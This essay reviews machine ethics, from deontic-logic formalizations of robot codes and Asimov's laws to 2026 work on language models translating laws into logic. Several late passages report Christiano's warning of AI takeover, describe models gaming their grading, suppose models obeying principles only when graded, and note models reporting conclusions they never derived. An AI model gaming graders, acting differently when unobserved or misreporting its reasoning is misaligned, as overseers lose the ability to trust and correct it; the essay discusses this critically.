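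Even a correct proof from a good code can lead to a wrong decision if the facts are false. Briggs illustrates this in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* with a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down somebody else's red tower, but it obeys the order "go straight" and drives into the tower, because it has no rule connecting the movement with the damage. After the programmers add this rule, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. A version that trusts its own sensors is fooled by the lie that the owner has given the tower away. A version that stops believing anyone who has issued a forbidden order avoids such tricks but is useless to an honest person who mixed up two towers.

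The hospital robots have the same weakness. Nothing in N determines whether pressing a particular switch counts as *term*, or whether a doctor has really authorized it. Bringsjord's group later took up part of this problem in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), which considers a system that has to weigh the arguments for contradictory reports from several robots. This helps when the reports disagree, but the system would still accept a lie that nobody contradicts.

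### Which card to turn

The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break it. Fewer than 25% of subjects found this solution. When the cards showed ages and drinks, and the rule was that people under 21 may not drink beer, 75% chose the right cards.

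Furbach and Schon treat the task as one of detecting cheats. The aim is to find what still needs to be checked, whereas an ordinary query tests whether a statement follows from what is known. They consider one card at a time and write the rule as a norm, P → □Q, where P means "the letter is A" and Q means "the number is 4". Then they add the visible side and use a tableau to list the possible situations. If every open branch contains the same obligation, the card must be turned to check whether that obligation is met. With an A showing, the hidden number may be 4 or 7, but □Q is on both branches, so the card must be turned.

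They also give a test for compliance. A situation complies with the norms if R can lead from it back to itself, making it one of its own ideal worlds, because every obligation in force there is then also fulfilled there. An A with a 7 on the back fails this test. The same loop would repair the hospital proof, because if a is reachable from itself, □(+!!) makes (+!!) true at a. Adding the loop amounts to assuming that the robots comply, as Bringsjord and colleagues did openly.

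The first formalization fails when a 7 is showing. One would like to derive that the other side ought not to be an A, but P → □Q yields no obligation about letters. In classical logic, P → Q is equivalent to ¬Q → ¬P. The equivalent of P → □Q is ◇¬Q → ¬P, which means that if a 7 is permitted, the letter is not an A. This is a statement about what is permitted, and it doesn't help someone who is looking at an actual 7. Furbach and Schon therefore add a second norm, which they call the pseudo-contrapositive:

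¬Q → □¬P.

With a 7 showing, Hyper confirms that □¬P now follows. The result is correct but not very impressive, because the people who wrote the new norm had already done the difficult part of Wason's task, leaving only one step from the norm and the visible 7 to the answer.

The repair also gives bad results for some norms. From the drinking rule, it produces "if someone is drinking beer, she ought not to be under 21". This is sensible as an instruction to check her age, but nobody has a duty to be older. The result is worse for Chisholm's thief, where "if a does not steal, a ought not to be punished" becomes "if a is punished, a ought to steal". Together with the prohibition of theft, this makes the code inconsistent as soon as anyone is punished.

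Furbach and Schon suggest that people find the drinking rule much easier because they already have mental models for it, from experience or even from evolution, whereas they have to construct models for the rule about letters and numbers. They mention a patient with brain damage, R.M., who scored 70% on rules about precautions, much like healthy subjects, but 31 percentage points lower on social rules. Separate box operators for the two kinds of rule could represent this difference. The explanation comes from the hypothesis about mental models rather than from the logic, since both of Wason's rules have exactly the same form, which gives no reason for one to be harder for Hyper than the other.

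### Birds that ought to fly

A second experiment in the same paper uses the box in a broader sense. When people are told that a student has an essay to write, and that she will study late in the library if she has one, 98% conclude that she will study late. Only 38% do when they are also told that she will study late if the library stays open. Furbach and Schon add the norm that if she studies late, the library ought to be open, and suggest that people hesitate because they cannot check whether it is. "Ought" here expresses an expectation about opening hours, so no one is at fault if the library is shut.

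RatioLog does the same thing when it renders "birds normally fly" as Bird → □Flies. Furbach and colleagues compare norms to rules with exceptions, since neither describes how things always are. But an exception is not a violation, and Tom the emu, unlike Chisholm's thief, has done nothing wrong by staying on the ground. RatioLog's ranking of arguments by specificity handles this better, because the strict rule that emus do not fly overrides the default that birds do, so Tom no longer counts as failing to do something he should.

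The box can also produce odd conclusions about Tom. If the rule that emus do not fly goes into the TBox, it also holds in the ideal worlds. Tom flies in all of those worlds, so he is not an emu in any of them, which means that he ought not to be an emu.

The formula Bird → □Flies is too weak to answer questions about an ordinary bird. Someone who asks LogAnswer whether a particular robin can fly wants the answer "yes", and a default rule would give that answer unless there was information to the contrary. Hyper can derive from Bird and this formula only that the robin ought to fly, just as it could derive from O* only that the robots ought to leave the life support on.

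## Asimov's laws, safety by design and the limits of written norms

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. Isaac Asimov set out three laws of robotics in the short story "Runaround" in 1942. In paraphrase, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a human, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

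Barthelmess and Furbach report that Asimov disliked the usual plot, in which a robot turns on its creator and the creator has to destroy it. Robots that obeyed his laws would make this ending unnecessary. But the laws still rest on the assumption that robots are dangerous, and in their 2013 essay Barthelmess and Furbach ask where this assumption comes from. They answer no to the title's question of whether we need Asimov's laws, then qualify their answer: "At least there is no need to teach these rules to our robots."

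### Where the fear of robots comes from

Barthelmess and Furbach begin with older accounts of artificial beings and find no fear in them. In the *Iliad*, golden handmaids who can reason and speak help the smith god Hephaestus in his workshop. Leonardo da Vinci designed a programmable vehicle and a mechanical lion. In the eighteenth century, people admired machines that wrote letters or played music, and also the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine that turned out to be a fake.

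They attribute the modern fear of robots partly to religion. The Abrahamic religions forbid humans to act like God, and stories such as the Tower of Babel describe the punishment for doing so. In the legend of the Golem, a rabbi in Prague makes a clay figure to protect the Jewish community, and it becomes a monster. The industrial revolution added a fear of machines because it made living and working conditions much worse for European workers. In England the Luddites destroyed weaving machines, and Parliament made this a capital crime. They argue that Japan had neither source of fear. Shinto attributes a spirit to lifeless things, and industrialization after the Second World War raised living standards. They conclude that there is "no real menace by robots" and that the fear stems from cultural history and religious traditions.

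This conclusion does not follow. The history of the fear explains why people have it, but whether it is justified depends on what the machines can do. The lack of fear in earlier centuries does not prove that today's fear is unjustified either, since a mechanical lion could do hardly any damage. The Golem legend even supports the fear if one reads it as a story about engineering. The Golem did its job well until the rabbi forgot to deactivate it for the Sabbath, so a mistake in operating a powerful machine caused the harm.

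The evidence for the cultural explanation is also weak. Barthelmess and Furbach mention experiments that found no difference between Japanese and American university faculty. They suggest that such highly educated people may not be typical. That may be right, but the only empirical comparison they cite still doesn't support their hypothesis. They also discuss the "uncanny valley", the unease that people feel about robots that look almost human, but this doesn't suggest a specifically Western fear. A Japanese robot designer, Masahiro Mori, described it in 1970, and one of the explanations they offer is that such robots remind people of death.

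### Protection built into the machine

The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on history. Modern cars keep to their lane, detect obstacles and brake by themselves. Engineers developed these functions to prevent accidents, without being asked to program Asimov's laws into the car. Barthelmess and Furbach write that for such cars the laws are "implicit consequences of their functionality". They make the same point about aircraft, in which computers now do much of the flying.

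These examples show that a machine can protect people without reasoning about norms. Norms are still necessary, because somebody must decide what the car should brake for and how many false alarms are acceptable, and the engineers must build the car to follow those decisions. The First Law also requires more than automatic braking. A car that stops in front of a pedestrian has injured nobody, but the clause about inaction would also oblige it to help a pedestrian whom another car is about to hit. This kind of design works best for machines with a few known functions, whose dangers the designers can list in advance. A general-purpose AI system that writes software and sends messages can do harm in ways that nobody has listed.

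### The claim of "no real menace" in 2026

In 2013 the claim fairly described parking assistants. Some prominent researchers now see AI as a serious danger. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, as Forbes Australia reported, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, added that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Christiano's reason is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If he is right, the design argument is also weaker, because developers choose what to reward but do not build the resulting behaviour piece by piece, the way engineers build brakes.

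Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a calmer view in the same month, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations, which change more slowly, will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. Christiano's three-year figure is one expert's judgement and cannot be tested in advance. But Kapoor and colleagues also call for institutional reform and better defences against AI risks, so even their position gives little support to the 2013 claim.

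Barthelmess and Furbach briefly discuss superintelligence in both essays, referring each time to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a "singularity" by 2045. In 2021 they describe this as the point at which a superintelligence develops itself further and humans can no longer control it, and they acknowledge that serious researchers expect it. They remark that the prediction sounds like science fiction and resembles the teaching of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, in which humanity, the universe and God finally become one. They also think most AI researchers want to build systems that support and cooperate with people. The idea's similarity to Teilhard's teaching and the researchers' good intentions do not bear on whether Kurzweil is right, and Barthelmess and Furbach do not argue directly against his prediction.

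### Armed robots

Barthelmess and Furbach make an exception for weapons in their claim that robots are no menace. Military robots and armed drones, they write, are explicitly intended to violate Asimov's laws. They therefore suggest a rule for people instead of robots, under which nobody may build or use robots that violate the First Law. Their model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prohibits the production and use of chemical weapons and requires their destruction. They admit that such a ban would be very difficult to monitor, because a harmless drone is easy to arm.

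Their main argument is that governments resort to force more readily when they can send machines, and that the public accepts drone strikes that it might not accept from manned aircraft. This argument applies equally to remotely piloted drones, so it supports a wider ban than one on autonomous weapons. In 2021 Barthelmess and Furbach also consider the opposing argument that robots could spare soldiers' lives. They add that AI-based decision systems react so fast that people can hardly correct them, which could lead to an accidental war. It can also be hard to tell how much control remains with humans. Their example is an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft in which an AI system operated sensors and navigation in 2020. The division of work between the system and the pilot was unclear, and treaty inspectors would face the same uncertainty.

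### The doubt of 2021

*Künstliche Intelligenz, quo vadis?* shifts the emphasis from whether robots need written norms to whether anyone can write suitable ones. The paper starts from the trolley problem, in which a train is about to run over five people and somebody at the switch can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. On a utilitarian view, sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. On the opposing view, the norm against harming anyone is stronger than the norm to save others, so one should leave the switch alone. Barthelmess and Furbach ask which view a programmer should build into an autonomous car.

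They then cite the June 2017 report of the ethics commission on automated driving, which Germany's transport minister had appointed. The commission wanted engineers to design vehicles to avoid accidents, much as in the 2013 argument. But it did not think that assessing an accident's consequences could be standardized well enough for a system to replace the decision of a morally competent driver. Barthelmess and Furbach extend this view from accidents to ethics in general. They write, in translation, that it does not seem feasible at present to formulate and thereby fix ethical norms in a way that an AI system could apply in complex and very varied situations.

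The trolley problem supports only part of this doubt. It shows that people disagree about which norm should prevail, but either answer is easy to program, for example as a single rule that the car must always minimize the number of deaths. The doubt therefore combines three difficulties: agreeing on a norm, stating it exactly, and getting the system to recognize when it applies.

Learned systems create a further problem, because a car that continues to learn on the road may behave differently from the car that inspectors approved, and nobody may be able to explain why. Given the technology of the time, the commission considered self-learning systems acceptable only for functions that do not directly affect safety. Barthelmess and Furbach think this avoids the problem. They also expect explanations from systems that assist doctors, sort job applications or control weapons.

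### Machine ethics as engineering and logic

Furbach's publications suggest that machine ethics is a problem for engineers and logicians, in which designers build safety into the machine and a theorem prover checks the rules. This view is an inference from reading the essays together with the logic papers, which Furbach wrote with different co-authors, and none of the works discussed here states it.

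The two lines of work seem to conflict. Furbach declared Asimov's laws unnecessary in 2013, but in 2014 he and Schon gave them as an example of the formal rules that robot ethics is about, and he and colleagues did the same in 2015. These statements are compatible if the rules are a tool for designers. A hospital, for example, could check a code for its robots before putting them into service, and the robots would never have to reason about it. This reading is also an inference, because the logic papers do not specify who would use the proofs.

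Neither of these papers formalizes Asimov's laws, and a short attempt shows that SDL is poorly suited to them. Let *order* mean that a human has given a certain order, *obey* that the robot carries it out, and *harm* that a human comes to harm. The First Law becomes □¬harm, and the Second Law, without its exception, becomes order → □obey. If carrying out the order would hurt somebody, □(obey → harm) is also true. Once somebody gives the order, every ideal world must contain obedience and therefore harm, which the First Law excludes, so the laws are inconsistent. Writing the exception into the condition, as in (order ∧ ¬harmful) → □obey, avoids this, but SDL has no general way to state that the First Law outranks the Second.

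Much in the essays is also political. Barthelmess and Furbach want a treaty on weapons, and in 2021 they call for a continuing public debate about the limits and dangers of AI, which they regard as neither good nor bad in itself. The description "engineering and logic" therefore fits the technical papers and the argument about cars, but not the position on weapons or the doubt they express in 2021.

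### Language models that translate norms into logic

Stating norms exactly has become much easier since 2021, because language models can draft the formulas. Typically, a model translates a text into logic or code, and a solver or another program then works out the consequences. How well this works depends largely on how much interpretation the text needs.

In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn American tax forms and their instructions into programs, with one function for each computed cell. They tested the programs on accountant-written returns that had not been used to produce them. GPT-6 was far more reliable at translating the rules into programs than at working out returns directly. For the 2025 tax year, its programs got 95% of the returns right at the first attempt and 100% after automatic repair, while working directly it got 38% right,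 or 66% with web search. Han and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 5.5's code for 50 cells with a reference version and proved that 43 were equivalent. Of the other seven, six contained mistakes by the model and one revealed a mistake in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

Institutional rules are harder. In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) translated the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology into formulas, using the axioms of SDL and quantifiers such as "for every student". Their system distinguished obligations, permissions and prohibitions with 86.9% accuracy and produced usable formulas for 351 of 443 rules. It did much worse on lease contracts, where "shall be entitled" expresses a permission, but the model was instructed to treat "shall" as a sign of obligation.

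Contracts also depend on unwritten assumptions. One non-disclosure agreement clause in *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer might conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this follows only if the agreement states that purpose. In the paper's experiment, five language models translated such clauses into logic, and the solver Z3 then determined whether a given statement followed, using the same kind of satisfiability test as Hyper. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 75%, while always choosing the most common answer would have given 48%. Two human annotators disagreed on 19% of the cases. All five models sometimes gave answers that contradicted the solver, without having carried out the formal reasoning, so it is safer to run the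 solver separately.

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, found a similar limit with the European data protection regulation. Their AI agents did well with rules that have explicit trigger conditions, but badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that are violated by inaction. Most failures came from how the agents represented the law rather than from faulty logic.

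A legal text may have no single correct translation into logic. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, describe an experiment in which three experienced coders formalized the same provisions of Australian copyright law. Working independently, they agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules. After settling on a common vocabulary, they agreed on 26% to 53%. Horner and colleagues also used language models to translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into a logic in which one rule can outrank another, as Asimov's First Law outranks the Second. A specially trained version of GPT-4o, now an old model, produced 45 rules, of which 36 matched rules in an expert version containing 52.

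A system must also find the rules that apply to a case. *DeonticBench* (2026) presents 6,232 tasks on taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing law, and in April 2026 leading models still performed poorly on the difficult ones. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models look up statutes as needed. This improved the best results but often made weaker models worse at numerical tasks.

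In all these cases an authority or the parties to a contract had already chosen the norms. This is not so for ethical arguments, as an experiment in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* illustrates. A language model translated 103 arguments, many of them from medical ethics, into logic, and a prover checked them. If a proof failed, the model could revise its explanation up to three times. GPT-4o did best with KD, another name for SDL, and reached a valid proof in 77.67% of cases. In one argument, a patient confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that one ought to give it. After the first proof failed, GPT-4o added the premise that one ought to treat the patient when the life-saving benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment no longer counts. This premise is the moral judgement that the argument was supposed to justify. The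 figure of 77.67% therefore counts completed proofs, whether or not the ethics in them were right.

Translation by language models thus answers the part of the 2021 doubt about exact formulation, at least for texts as explicit as a tax form, but people still have to choose the norms. *Principles2Plan* (2025) describes a prototype that also addresses the variety of situations. A language model derives specific rules for a robot's situation from general principles such as beneficence, so nobody has to fix the rules once and for all. A human helps to refine these rules before the robot plans its actions, because applying such principles is "nuanced, context-dependent, and often controversial".

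### Written principles for training models

AI developers now teach written rules to their machines, though in ordinary language. Barthelmess and Furbach considered teaching rules to machines unnecessary in 2013. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version mainly explains values and relies on the model's judgement, with only a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and ranks instructions by their source, so that a user cannot override the company's basic rules. Asimov ranked his laws of robotics for a similar purpose.

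This approach addresses the problem of applying norms in complex and varied situations. A language model can apply a principle such as honesty to a case its developers never considered, without anyone first defining honesty in a formula. But Hyper and Z3 cannot prove anything about the model's behaviour, because the principle is not a formula and the behaviour comes from a trained network. The 2021 concern about unexplained decisions also remains. A language model can give a reason for a decision, but that reason need not be what produced it, just as the models in the contract experiment reported conclusions without having done the formal reasoning. If Christiano is right about training, a model may also learn to satisfy its graders but not follow the principles when nobody is grading it.
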